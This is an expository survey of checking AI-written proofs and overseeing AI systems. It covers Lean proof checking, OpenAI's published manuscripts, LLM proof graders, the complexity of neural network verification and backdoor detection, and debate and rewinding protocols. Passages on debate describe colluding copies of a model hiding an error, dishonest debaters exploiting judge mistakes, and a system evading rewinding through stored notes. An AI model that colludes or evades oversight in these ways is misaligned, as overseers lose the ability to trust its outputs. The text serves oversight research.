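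Filling in only some of a proof's gaps may not be enough. The system in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) wrote solutions to open conjectures in number theory, with limited formalization. Human experts later found some of the solutions incorrect.

### What a lemma hides

A lemma is a result that a proof establishes once and then reuses. Suppose the basic rule is that if we can reach a number n, we can also reach n+1. Applying it twice proves Lemma 1, that we can reach n+2. Applying Lemma 1 twice proves Lemma 2, that we can reach n+4. After 30 lemmas, each two steps long, the proof establishes that we can reach n+2^30. Without lemmas, it would need 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, applications of the basic rule. A proof with d layers of lemmas can replace one with 2^d steps.

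The same doubling occurs in real mathematics. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, measured it in Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics written in Lean. They computed how long each of its roughly 460,000 definitions and theorems would be if every reference were replaced by its full contents. This expanded length roughly doubles with each layer of references. Mathlib has up to about 300 layers, and the longest expansion has about 10^104 symbols. The text people wrote does not get longer with depth, and its median length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens.

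A machine that reads every line checks each lemma once and then relies on it, so its work depends on the proof's length with lemmas. Depth is a poor predictor of that length. A resolution step uses two earlier clauses, so a refutation of depth d needs at most 2^(d+1) − 1 clauses, however many clauses the formula has. This limit is a useful 2,047 at depth 10, but at depth 300 it is about 4×10^90, which is too large to help estimate the actual work.

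A reader also has to remember the earlier results that later steps still need. Proof theorists call the number of these results the proof's space. In the proof with 30 lemmas, the reader only ever needs the previous one. If a proof branches in two at every level, the reader can finish one branch before starting the next and remember about one result per level. But a step that combines 50 unrelated lemmas requires the reader to remember all 50, even if the proof is shallow.

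*The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports about 27 direct dependencies per definition or theorem, including ones that Lean inserts automatically. It also reports that developers use a median of 1.6% of the material they import. A reader therefore needs only a small part of the library for any one result, but has to know which part.

A reader who looks for an error by sampling steps at random has to check more steps in a longer proof. If one step of a 10,000-step proof is wrong, checking 100 steps gives a 1% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires checking 9,500. Sampling can also miss the effects of a wrong lemma, since every later step may follow correctly from it. One remedy is to encode the proof so that a single error affects many positions. Another is to have a second AI system point out the step that the overseer should check.

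### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. Users only have to trust a small part of it, the kernel, to check the steps correctly. The author of a proof, human or AI, usually writes short commands called tactics, such as "simplify this expression". A tactic may search for a long time, but it has to turn whatever it finds into explicit steps, all of which the kernel checks. A faulty tactic can waste time, but a correct kernel will reject any false step it produces.

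This also means the visible text can be much shorter than what the kernel reads. Aksenov and colleagues point out that some tactics are a single word in the file but expand into many internal references.

Some steps also require the kernel to compute. It accepts that two expressions are equal if evaluating them gives the same result, which is immediate for 2 + 2 and 4. But an author can write a program that tests whether a number is prime, prove once that the program is correct, and then prove that a particular number is prime by having the kernel run the program. Checking that one-line proof takes as long as running the program. A line of a few dozen symbols could require 2^100 steps. Checking time therefore depends on the number of computation steps as well as the length of the written proof, and is not polynomial in the length alone. An overseer can reject any proof that exceeds a time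 limit. This may rule out a correct proof, but it never causes a false one to be accepted.

The 17 hours that OpenAI reported for the Navier–Stokes proof cover both writing the formal version and checking it. Writing is usually most of the work, so the final check may have taken much less time.

A large formalization also takes less checking than its size suggests if the kernel has already checked the library it builds on. *TheoremGraph* (2026) counts 5,108 definitions and theorems in a project on the prime number theorem, 4,125 in one on sphere packing and 2,368 in one on Fermat's Last Theorem. Most of these projects' dependencies are in Mathlib, which the kernel doesn't have to check again for each project.

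### Somebody still has to read the statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what a reader thinks it means. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing a real number by zero also gives 0. A reader who doesn't know this can misunderstand a formula that looks familiar. A statement can also be true but useless because its assumptions contradict each other.

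Reading the statement is often much less work than reading the proof. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results in a 249-page collection with Lean proofs. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), the proofs do not contain "sorry", the word that marks an unproven step in Lean. A reader who trusts the checker can examine the formal statements of the ten results instead of all 249 pages.

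Those statements may use definitions that are new to the project, and the reader has to check these too. A natural parameter for this part of the work is therefore the number of unvetted definitions that a statement depends on. This number can be small even if the proof is enormous, and a program can list the definitions.

The overseer also has to make sure that the proof file proves the agreed statement and not an easier one. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026), written by the developer of a registry for formal proofs, recommends keeping the statements in a separate directory. Two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, then check the proofs against those statements, and the registry lets human experts sign off on the statements.

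A paper and its formal proof may still contain different arguments. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but readers of the paper can't rely on Lean to have checked its steps.

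### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". The manuscripts came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model, and they form 372 families of related results. On average, each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that many came with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned some of the unformalized results could contain issues.

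The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. A referee who read only one of the two manuscripts that used the faulty construction could have found that every step followed correctly from it.

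About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, mathematicians have to fill the gaps themselves. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

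If one referee spent a week on each of the 719 remaining manuscripts, reading them all would take almost 14 years. Deciding which ones to read also takes work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found only seven relevant. One of those seven had a Lean proof. For such a collection, the number of unformalized manuscripts and the size of their gaps matter more to the overseer than the total number of pages.

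### How reliably do language models find errors?

Language models can check informal proofs quickly, but they accept some that are wrong. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) used GPT-5 to judge 48 attempted proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven. Taking the majority of five judgements did not solve the problem. If GPT-5 had erred independently and with the same probability each time, a majority would have accepted only about one of the 48. Repeating the check therefore helps little when the model keeps making the same mistake about a proof.

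Stricter instructions catch more errors but reject more correct proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a varied set of prompts led small models to find the vast majority of errors, but also to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Better ways of combining judgements help somewhat. A method in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduced grading error by 14% compared with an earlier grader.

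These experiments don't separate the effects of length and difficulty, since hard problems tend to have longer proofs. But models can fail even when the problems and answers are short. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked language models to write, check and complete proofs in very simple formal languages. The problems and expected answers typically fill only a few pages. The best models did well on several basic tasks but were far from solving the hardest ones, especially those that require reasoning about many combinations at once or writing out a proof in small steps.

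Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write proofs with local errors that they can detect when given the step alone. An overseer could therefore have a model check each step separately, but false alarms would add up over a long proof, as they do when a model labels the entries of a long log.

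## Is a neural network easy to verify when it has few inputs or few layers?

An overseer who uses a language model to check proofs or label log entries may want a guarantee about the model itself, since its mistakes add up over a long proof or log. Neural network verification is the task of proving that a network's outputs stay in a permitted set for every input in a given region. For example, an engineer might want to prove that an image classifier's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range. The number of inputs d and the number of layers ℓ are natural parameters, but verification is W[1]-hard in d even for networks with a single hidden layer.

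### Cutting the inputs into regions

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. Each hidden neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, adds a constant and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The output layer omits the last step, so a network with ℓ layers has ℓ−1 hidden layers.

With two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line. A hundred neurons give a hundred lines, which cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions. Within a region, the same neurons stay active, so the output is a linear function of the inputs, and linear programming quickly finds its largest value there. With d inputs, the lines become hyperplanes, and n neurons create at most about n^d regions. Each further hidden layer can cut every region into about n^d smaller ones, so a network with ℓ−1 hidden layers has at most about n^((ℓ−1)d)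 regions.

For n = 100, ℓ = 3 and d = 10, this bound is 10^40, but it leaves out constant factors that matter here. A hundred hyperplanes cut ten-dimensional space into at most 2×10^13 regions, so two hidden layers create at most about 4×10^26 regions. Checking that many at a billion per second would still take 12 billion years.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, investigated whether an algorithm can do much better than list the regions. They presented a first version at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and extended it in September 2026. The simplest question they study is whether any input gives a positive output. If positive outputs are forbidden, a "yes" means the network is unsafe. They proved that this problem is W[ℓ−1]-hard in d for every fixed ℓ ≥ 2, so each additional layer raises the proven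 hardness by one level of the W-hierarchy.

### Turning a clique into a network

The proof for one hidden layer is a reduction from multicoloured clique. In this problem, each vertex of a graph has one of k colours, and the task is to find a clique with exactly one vertex of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and each input's value selects a vertex of that colour.

Suppose the red vertices have the numbers 1 and 2, the green ones 4 and 8, and the blue ones 13 and 21. For each vertex, three neurons produce a bump of height 1 that is zero unless the input for that vertex's colour is close to its number. For each edge, three more neurons produce a ridge of height 1 along the points where the inputs for its endpoints' colours add up to the sum of the endpoints' numbers. The output is the sum of all bumps and ridges.

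If vertices 1, 8 and 13 form a clique, the inputs 1, 8 and 13 hit three bumps and the three ridges for the sums 9, 14 and 21, so the output is 6. If the graph has no such clique, every choice of inputs misses at least one colour's bumps or one colour pair's ridges, so the output is at most 5. Subtracting 5 gives a network whose output is positive for some choice of inputs exactly when such a clique exists.

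The construction needs vertex numbers for which no two pairs have the same sum. If the red vertices were numbered 1 and 2 and the green ones 3 and 4, the ridge for an edge between 1 and 4 would also pass through the point for 2 and 3, even if those two were not adjacent.

In deeper networks, the k inputs select which k variables of a logical formula are true. The first hidden layer decodes the selection, and each later layer evaluates one level of the formula's "and"s or "or"s. The additional layers therefore act like the large gates that define the W-hierarchy.

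### One input is enough

Verification remains hard for a network with a single input if the number of layers can grow. Froese and colleagues encode all k choices as the digits of one number. With ten variables, for example, the input 472 selects variables 4, 7 and 2. Each of the first k hidden layers extracts one digit, and the remaining layers evaluate the formula. With one input, the problem is therefore NP-hard, and with ℓ as the parameter it is hard for every level W[t] of the W-hierarchy.

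Verification is not in FPT even when the parameters are both the number of inputs, d, and the number of layers, ℓ, because it is already W[1]-hard in d when ℓ is fixed at 2. It is in XP when the parameter is the product of ℓ and d, because an algorithm can list the network's linear regions.

Under the ETH, listing regions is essentially optimal, because for fixed ℓ no algorithm takes f(d)·N^o(d) steps on a network whose description has length N. This bound would still have support if the reported refutations of the ETH were correct. The reduction turns a clique of size k into a network with k inputs, so the bound also follows from Szeider's hypothesis. The W-hardness results do not depend on either assumption.

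### Questions that stay easy with few inputs

Some other questions about a network are easier, at least with one hidden layer. The table uses d as the parameter:

| Question | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output ever positive? | W[1]-hard | W[2]-hard |
| Do two different inputs ever give the same output? | FPT | W[1]-hard |
| Is the output ever different from zero? | Polynomial time | W[1]-hard |
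| Does the network fail to be convex? | Polynomial time | W[1]-hard |

The question in the second row is whether the network is not injective. For one hidden layer, an earlier algorithm by Froese and co-authors answers it in (d+1)^d times a polynomial number of steps. At d = 10, the exponential factor is about 2.6×10^10, regardless of the number of neurons.

Another exception concerns the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its inputs. Froese and colleagues compute it efficiently for input-convex networks, in which all weights after the first layer are nonnegative. The time depends on how one measures the change:

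- If the size of a change is the sum of the changes to all inputs, the constant equals the greatest sensitivity to any single input. Finding it takes 2d linear programs, or 20 at d = 10.
- If the size is the largest change to any one input, all inputs can move at once. The algorithm solves one linear program for each of the 2^d combinations of increases and decreases, or 1,024 at d = 10.

With straight-line distance, computing the constant exactly is W[1]-hard even for input-convex networks with one hidden layer, although an FPT algorithm can approximate it to any desired accuracy. For general networks with two hidden layers, even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is W[1]-hard.

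In all the tractable cases, an algorithm can answer the question without going through the regions. With one hidden layer, each bend in the function runs along an entire hyperplane, so a program can test for convexity by examining the hyperplanes one at a time. With a second hidden layer, a network can be nonzero inside one small box and zero everywhere else, and an algorithm has to search for the box. Input-convex networks can't contain a bump like this at any depth, because a convex function can't rise and then fall again.

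Convexity also helps with verification itself. If each of the d inputs may vary within an interval, a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner of the resulting box, so evaluating the network at all 2^d corners shows whether its output can exceed a limit. But a classifier compares several outputs, and the difference between two convex functions need not be convex. Every network with one hidden layer is the difference between two input-convex networks, one containing the neurons with positive output weights and the other containing those with negative output weights. Checking whether one convex score can exceed another is therefore W[1]-hard again.

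### Checking an explanation of a network

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a network produces its outputs, for instance by finding a circuit, a small part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour. Adolfi and co-authors applied parameterized complexity to interpretability in 2025.

The results on zero outputs imply that explanations can be hard to check. Suppose somebody claims that a network with two hidden layers computes a certain simple function. We can check this by subtracting a network for that function and testing whether the result is zero for every input, but that test is W[1]-hard in d. It is also W[1]-hard to decide whether a network with two hidden layers could be replaced by one with a single hidden layer.

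Finding a circuit also requires searching over the possible sets of neurons. For each set, confirming that the circuit matches the full network on every input in a region is a verification problem.

### Backdoors and faulty weights

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) uses classical complexity theory to classify guarantees that a buyer of a trained network might want. One is non-interference, which means that the output does not depend on a private part of the input. Checking this for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, so it is as hard as showing that a formula has no satisfying assignment. The same is true of checking counterfactual fairness, which means that changing a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, does not change the decision.

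Backdoors are harder to rule out. An attacker who controls the training data can make a network give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called a trigger. To find a backdoor, an overseer has to determine whether some trigger works for all the relevant inputs. Wurm proved that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if triggers are built from a finite set of values. Unless the hierarchy collapses, the overseer therefore can't replace the search for triggers with polynomially many ordinary robustness checks.

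It is even harder to verify guarantees that must hold despite small errors in the weights, which can come from radiation or imprecise analog hardware. In ordinary verification only the inputs vary, and the conditions stay linear because the weights are constants. When the weights vary too, unknown numbers multiply each other from layer to layer, and verification becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even if every neuron just outputs its weighted sum, a case in which ordinary verification takes polynomial time.

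### Does random noise remove the hard cases?

The networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights, and a trained network might never look like them. In some other problems, adding a little random noise to a hard instance makes it easy to solve. This explains why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice even though it is slow in the worst case.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that exactly verifying a network with one hidden layer can remain hard when random noise is added to its parameters. The proof turns a formula with m clauses into a network whose largest output is a third of the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied together. For m = 600, a satisfiable formula gives a maximum output of 200, while a formula in which at most 90% of the clauses can be satisfied together gives at most 180.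 A verifier that can tell whether the output ever exceeds 190 can therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula, which is NP-hard.

He then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, to every weight. The combined effect of the noise grows in proportion to m, but so does the margin of 10 on either side of the threshold. The probability that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). An exact verifier that was fast on average after adding noise to any given network would therefore give a fast randomized algorithm for NP-complete problems.

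The number of inputs, d, grows with the formula in this construction, so the theorem leaves open whether noise helps when d is small. Soltanalian also does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

### What verification tools achieve

Developers compare their tools each year in VNN-COMP, whose 2026 edition was scheduled for July in Lisbon. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven tools and 25 sets of benchmarks, including these:

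| Benchmark | Inputs | Weights and other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 30 | 4,000 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| ViT, image classification with attention | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| VGGNet16, image classification | 150,528 | 138 million |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 instances in the competition's main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. The main track did not include ViT or VGGNet16.

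The number of regions does not reliably predict how long these tools take. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, so the bound is 50^30, or about 10^51 regions. Yet when researchers first verified these networks, some properties took only seconds, while others took days or never finished. The competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

Verification tools avoid checking most regions by first calculating how large or small each neuron's weighted sum can get for the inputs in question. If the sum is always positive or always negative, the neuron is stable, meaning it behaves linearly on all those inputs and doesn't need to be split into cases. With u unstable neurons, at most 2^u cases remain, and each can be checked with linear programming. Verification is therefore in FPT with u as the parameter. At u = 20, there are at most about a million cases, however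 many inputs and layers the network has.

A program can calculate u before it starts the search, and u is often smaller when the permitted changes to the input are smaller. But u also depends on how the network is written. One of the competition's benchmarks, ReluSplitter, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with fewer stable neurons, which makes the same property harder to verify. Developers can also use training methods meant to make verification easier, and another benchmark includes networks trained this way.

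The people who propose the competition's benchmarks choose the networks and time limits, and some remove instances that a basic method can solve. The results therefore do not show how often verification succeeds on typical networks.

The tested networks also differ greatly from large language models, which rely on attention, a mechanism that weighs parts of the input against each other. Attention is not piecewise linear, so the count of linear regions does not apply to it. The networks in the ViT benchmark have only two or three layers with three attention heads each, to keep the benchmark manageable, and they classify about 60% of images correctly. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only the small network, with one hidden layer, that classifies the list.

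The tools can be wrong. When the organizers allowed for tiny rounding errors, they counted 437 incorrect or unsupported results from SobolBox, which relies on sampling, and between 2 and 20 from each of four other tools. They can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, although sometimes the same input violated the property on one computer and not on another. A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, and Kaulen and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs of such claims as a long-term goal for the competition.

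### Verifying a model or checking its output

Computing one output of a network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons takes 11,100 multiplications. An overseer can test directly whether that output is in the permitted set. The bound of 10^40 regions matters only when the overseer needs a guarantee about every input.

If the output is a proof or a program, checking it may take much more work, but that work does not depend on the size of the network that produced it. Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person, a small network or a very large one wrote it. The overseer doesn't need to know how many neurons are unstable, or even have access to the weights.

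A check covers only one output, so the overseer has to repeat it for each new one. A network with a backdoor can pass every check until the trigger appears. Checking outputs still protects the overseer then, if the check detects the bad output before anyone acts on it.

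## How few checks does a judge need when two AI systems argue?

An overseer who only checks outputs may still face more material than anyone can read. Checking random steps of a long proof will probably miss a single error. If a second AI system searches the proof and names the wrong step, the overseer has to check only that step.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, who decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They showed that if the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge works in polynomial time, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE.

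One such problem is whether a system of components can reach a forbidden state. Suppose the system has ten components with 20 states each, and one debater, Alice, claims that it can get from its starting state to the forbidden one. She names the global state that the system passes through halfway. If her claim is false, at least one half of the route is impossible, and her opponent, Bob, picks that half. They repeat this on the half he picked. One step remains after 44 rounds, because 2^44 is more than the number of global states (about 10^13). The judge only has to look up that step in the components' transition tables, even if Alice searched for hours to find the route.

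Developers can buy more computing power for the debaters, but a human judge can read only so much in a day.

### Counting what the judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's work in a debate by how many bits the judge reads. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question is the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect for the debater with the correct answer to always be able to win. The bits can come from the input or from the debaters' messages, and each one can determine where the judge looks next. The measure doesn't count the length of the messages or the computation used to produce them.

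Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive two upper bounds by writing the question as a circuit of two-input "and" and "or" gates. For the first bound, the debaters walk down the circuit from its output. Suppose Alice claims the output is 0 and Bob claims it is 1. An "and" gate outputs 0 only if at least one of its inputs is 0, so at each "and" gate Alice points to an input she says is 0. An "or" gate outputs 1 only if at least one of its inputs is 1, so at each "or" gate Bob points to an input he says is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the original input. Alice wins if that bit is 0, and Bob wins if it is 1.

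For example, the circuit (x₁ or x₂) and (x₃ or x₄) outputs 0 on the input 1, 0, 0, 0. Alice points to the second bracket, where both bits are 0, so Bob loses whichever bit he picks. If x₄ were 1, the output would be 1, and Bob could find a 1 in whichever bracket Alice chose.

The judge reads one bit for each move and then one input bit, so it reads at most one bit more than the depth of the circuit, which is the number of gates on the longest path. A balanced circuit with 2^20 inputs, about a million, has depth 20, so the judge reads 21 bits. But a long computation in which every step uses the previous result can have a depth in the millions, and the judge then has to read millions of moves.

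Cross-examination avoids this. Alice writes out the value of every gate, and Bob points to one whose value does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice's values are all consistent but give the output 1, Bob points to the output gate and wins. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three one-bit values, those of the gate he points to and its two inputs. In a circuit with s gates, the pointer takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits in total. For a circuit with 2^30 gates, Alice writes about 134 megabytes and the judge reads 33 bits. The depth of the circuit makes no difference.

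### Why the cost is logarithmic

Cross-examination also works on the judge's own computation. If a debate requires a polynomial-time judge to read the whole transcript, Alice can add a gate-by-gate record of that judge's computation, and Bob can point to an error in it. The computation has polynomially many gates, so the new judge reads only O(log n) bits for an input of n bits. In the debate about ten components, Alice and Bob exchange about 2,200 bits. If a circuit with 100,000 gates can compute the verdict from these, the new judge needs to read only 20 bits.

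The converse also holds. A judge who reads a·log₂ n bits can look in at most n^a different places across all possible answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the debaters can skip every round the judge never reads, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. A table of polynomial size can list where the judge looks next after each sequence of answers. With O(log n) bits, a judge can therefore settle exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with the help of one polynomial-size table for each input length.

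No protocol can do much better. If the correct answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must be able to read any of them, which takes at least log₂ n queries. Letting the judge choose at random what to read, and be wrong up to a third of the time, lowers this bound by only three queries.

For an input of a million bits, the lower bound is 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that around 20 queries are enough however complex the question is, but this ignores the constant factor in O(log n). With cross-examination, the judge reads 43 bits if the circuit has n² gates and 63 if it has n³, both tiny compared with the input.

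Proving that a specific problem in NP requires the judge to read at least log₂ n + 6 bits would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. It would imply that circuits for the problem need at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem is about 5n.

### When 33 bits are not enough

A program can follow Bob's pointer and fetch the values, so a human judge only has to decide whether one step is correct. This works only if the debater with the correct answer tries to win. If Alice and Bob are copies of the same model and both prefer the wrong answer, Bob can report that he found no error, and the judge will accept Alice's claim.

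The judge must also be able to assess the step without the rest of the argument. The value of a gate depends only on its two inputs, but a step in an ordinary argument may depend on how a word was used ten pages earlier. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their assessments of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

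Finally, the judge must be right about whichever step the debaters dispute, so high average accuracy is not enough. Suppose a judge gets only one gate in a million wrong. In a circuit with 2^30 gates, that is about 1,000 gates, and a dishonest Bob can search for one of them and point to it.

### Errors that the honest side cannot find

Even if Bob is honest and wants to win, he may be unable to name the error. Suppose N is the product of two unknown 300-digit primes. A fast test can show that N is composite without revealing a divisor. Alice falsely claims that N is prime and supports this with two subclaims: no number in the lower half of the range from 2 to √N divides N, and no number in the upper half does.

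Bob has run the test, so he knows that one subclaim is false, but he would have to factor N to find out which. If he guesses, Alice splits the half he picked in the same way, and he has to guess about 1,000 times in a row. He almost certainly ends up at a number that does not divide N, and Alice wins.

This is an obfuscated argument, in which the honest side knows there is an error but cannot find it. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020. It doesn't arise in the bounds on debate query complexity because they assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor N. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a logarithmic number of queries is still enough when the debaters' computing power is limited.

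In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate, which restricts what Alice may argue. Both debaters must follow a fixed procedure short enough for either to carry out. If the procedure is the fast test, Bob can run it himself and point to the first step where Alice's record is wrong.

The procedure may include questions to people, whose answers can vary. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol for this case. At each step, Alice reports the probability that the next bit of the record is 1. Bob estimates the same probability by sampling and can object if her figure is too far off. If he objects, the judge samples that one step many times and decides who is right.

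The judge can't detect very small errors in Alice's figures, and these might add up over a long procedure. The protocol therefore requires the procedure to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result changes by at most K times that amount. A procedure that asks one randomly chosen question and adopts the answer has K = 1. A procedure that returns "yes" only if 1,000 questions are all answered "yes" can have K close to 1,000.

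The number of samples the judge needs grows with K² and does not depend on the length of the procedure. But the protocol's constants are so large that even at K = 1, the formula gives about 20 million samples for a single disputed step, which is far too many if each sample is a human judgement.

In prover-estimator debate (2025), Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and Bob assigns a probability to each. Alice then has to show which of his estimates is wrong, so Bob no longer has to locate the error himself. In the factoring example, Bob can say that the divisor is equally likely to be in either half. Alice can't exploit this, because she doesn't know where the divisor is either.

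According to Holland and colleagues, an honest debater can then win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, under certain stability assumptions. Roughly, these assumptions require that a small change in the probabilities of the subclaims doesn't change the probability of the main claim by much.

Long chains of reasoning are not stable in this sense. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent steps all being true, raising the probability of each step from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the probability of the conclusion from 37% to 90%. Conventional mathematical proofs have this form, since one false step breaks them. The guarantee suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence better than those that rest on a long deduction.

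### One system that the judge can rewind

All these protocols assume that one of the two debaters argues for the truth. Ordinary computations don't require this assumption, because a single untrusted system can prove the answer to any PSPACE problem to a polynomial-time judge. But the classical methods fail if the computation includes questions to a person or another black box whose workings the judge cannot see. A judge cannot efficiently check arbitrary computations of this kind with only one untrusted system.

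In July 2026, Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi showed that this is possible if the computation is robust. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the answers to its questions never changes its output. For example, if it asks 1,000 questions and ε is 0.1, the output must stay the same when up to 100 answers are wrong. Guan, Kalai and colleagues then reduced the judge's work in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026).

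The judge here can be a program that puts questions to a person. The protocol has three stages:

1. The AI system records all the answers and the value of every gate, and encodes the record with an error-correcting code.
2. The judge reads a few positions of the encoded record to check that the answers lead to the claimed output.
3. The judge picks some questions at random, asks the person and compares the replies with the record.

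If the claimed output is wrong but the rest of the record is consistent, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. A random sample of (ln 6)/ε questions then misses every wrong answer with probability at most 1/6. The sample size is 18 questions for ε = 0.1 and 180 for ε = 0.01, however many questions the whole computation involves.

The judge never reads the full record, so the system could try to invent each position when the judge asks for it and adapt later replies to earlier requests. Rewinding prevents this. The judge saves a snapshot of the system once the system has fixed its record, and restores that snapshot before each request so that the system has no memory of the others. Rewinding fails if the system can store notes somewhere the judge does not reset.

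The protocol uses no cryptography. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage now that AI systems are challenging the kind of hardness assumptions cryptography relies on. They cite the reported refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis as an example.

They tested the protocol on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, with a small classifier in place of the person. Given six pixels of an image, the classifier identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. The computation ran it on many random sets of six pixels and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a particular digit.

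As the number of questions grew from 256 to about 67 million, the median number the judge had to ask stayed between 74 and 80, with an error probability of at most 2^−40. At the largest size, the judge took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, while the system producing the proof took about 60 times as long as a direct run.

This shows that the protocol works as designed, but the task did not need it. Guan and colleagues point out that a judge alone could estimate a majority vote by sampling about as many questions. They also selected 50 images for which the computation was robust, and they did not count the resources needed to save and restore the system, which could be substantial for a large model.

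The robustness condition may be hard to meet in practice. One of the paper's motivating examples is an AI system that reads hundreds of pages of records to determine which laws a company has violated. If a single e-mail proves a violation, changing one answer can change the output. With 1,000 questions, ε would be below 0.001, and the judge would have to ask all of them.

### When the judge makes mistakes

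Zhang and colleagues replace the faultless judge with a person who sometimes makes mistakes when checking. The person questions one language model about a fixed claim, with no opposing model. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it after enough checks have passed.

Suppose a person carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, and a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q. A false claim then passes a check with probability at most 1 − c(1−q), which is 0.51 for q = 0.5 and c = 0.98. If a claim must pass five checks to be accepted, a false claim is accepted with probability at most 0.51^5, or about 3.5%.

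But each check also gives a true claim a chance to fail. If the model always answers adequately, a true claim passes all five checks with probability at least 0.98^5, or about 90%. Using ten checks lowers the maximum chance of accepting a false claim to 0.1%, but it also lowers the minimum chance of accepting a true one to about 82%.

Splitting a large check into small ones can still help. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of two matrices. The person can multiply the matrices directly, or carry out five quick random tests, each of which a wrong product passes with probability at most one half. They set the total effort to be equal and aimed to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of correct ones:

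| Method | Wrong product accepted, at most | Correct product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply directly | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five tests meet both targets, but Zhang and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, how mentally demanding each task is. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, it meets both targets too.

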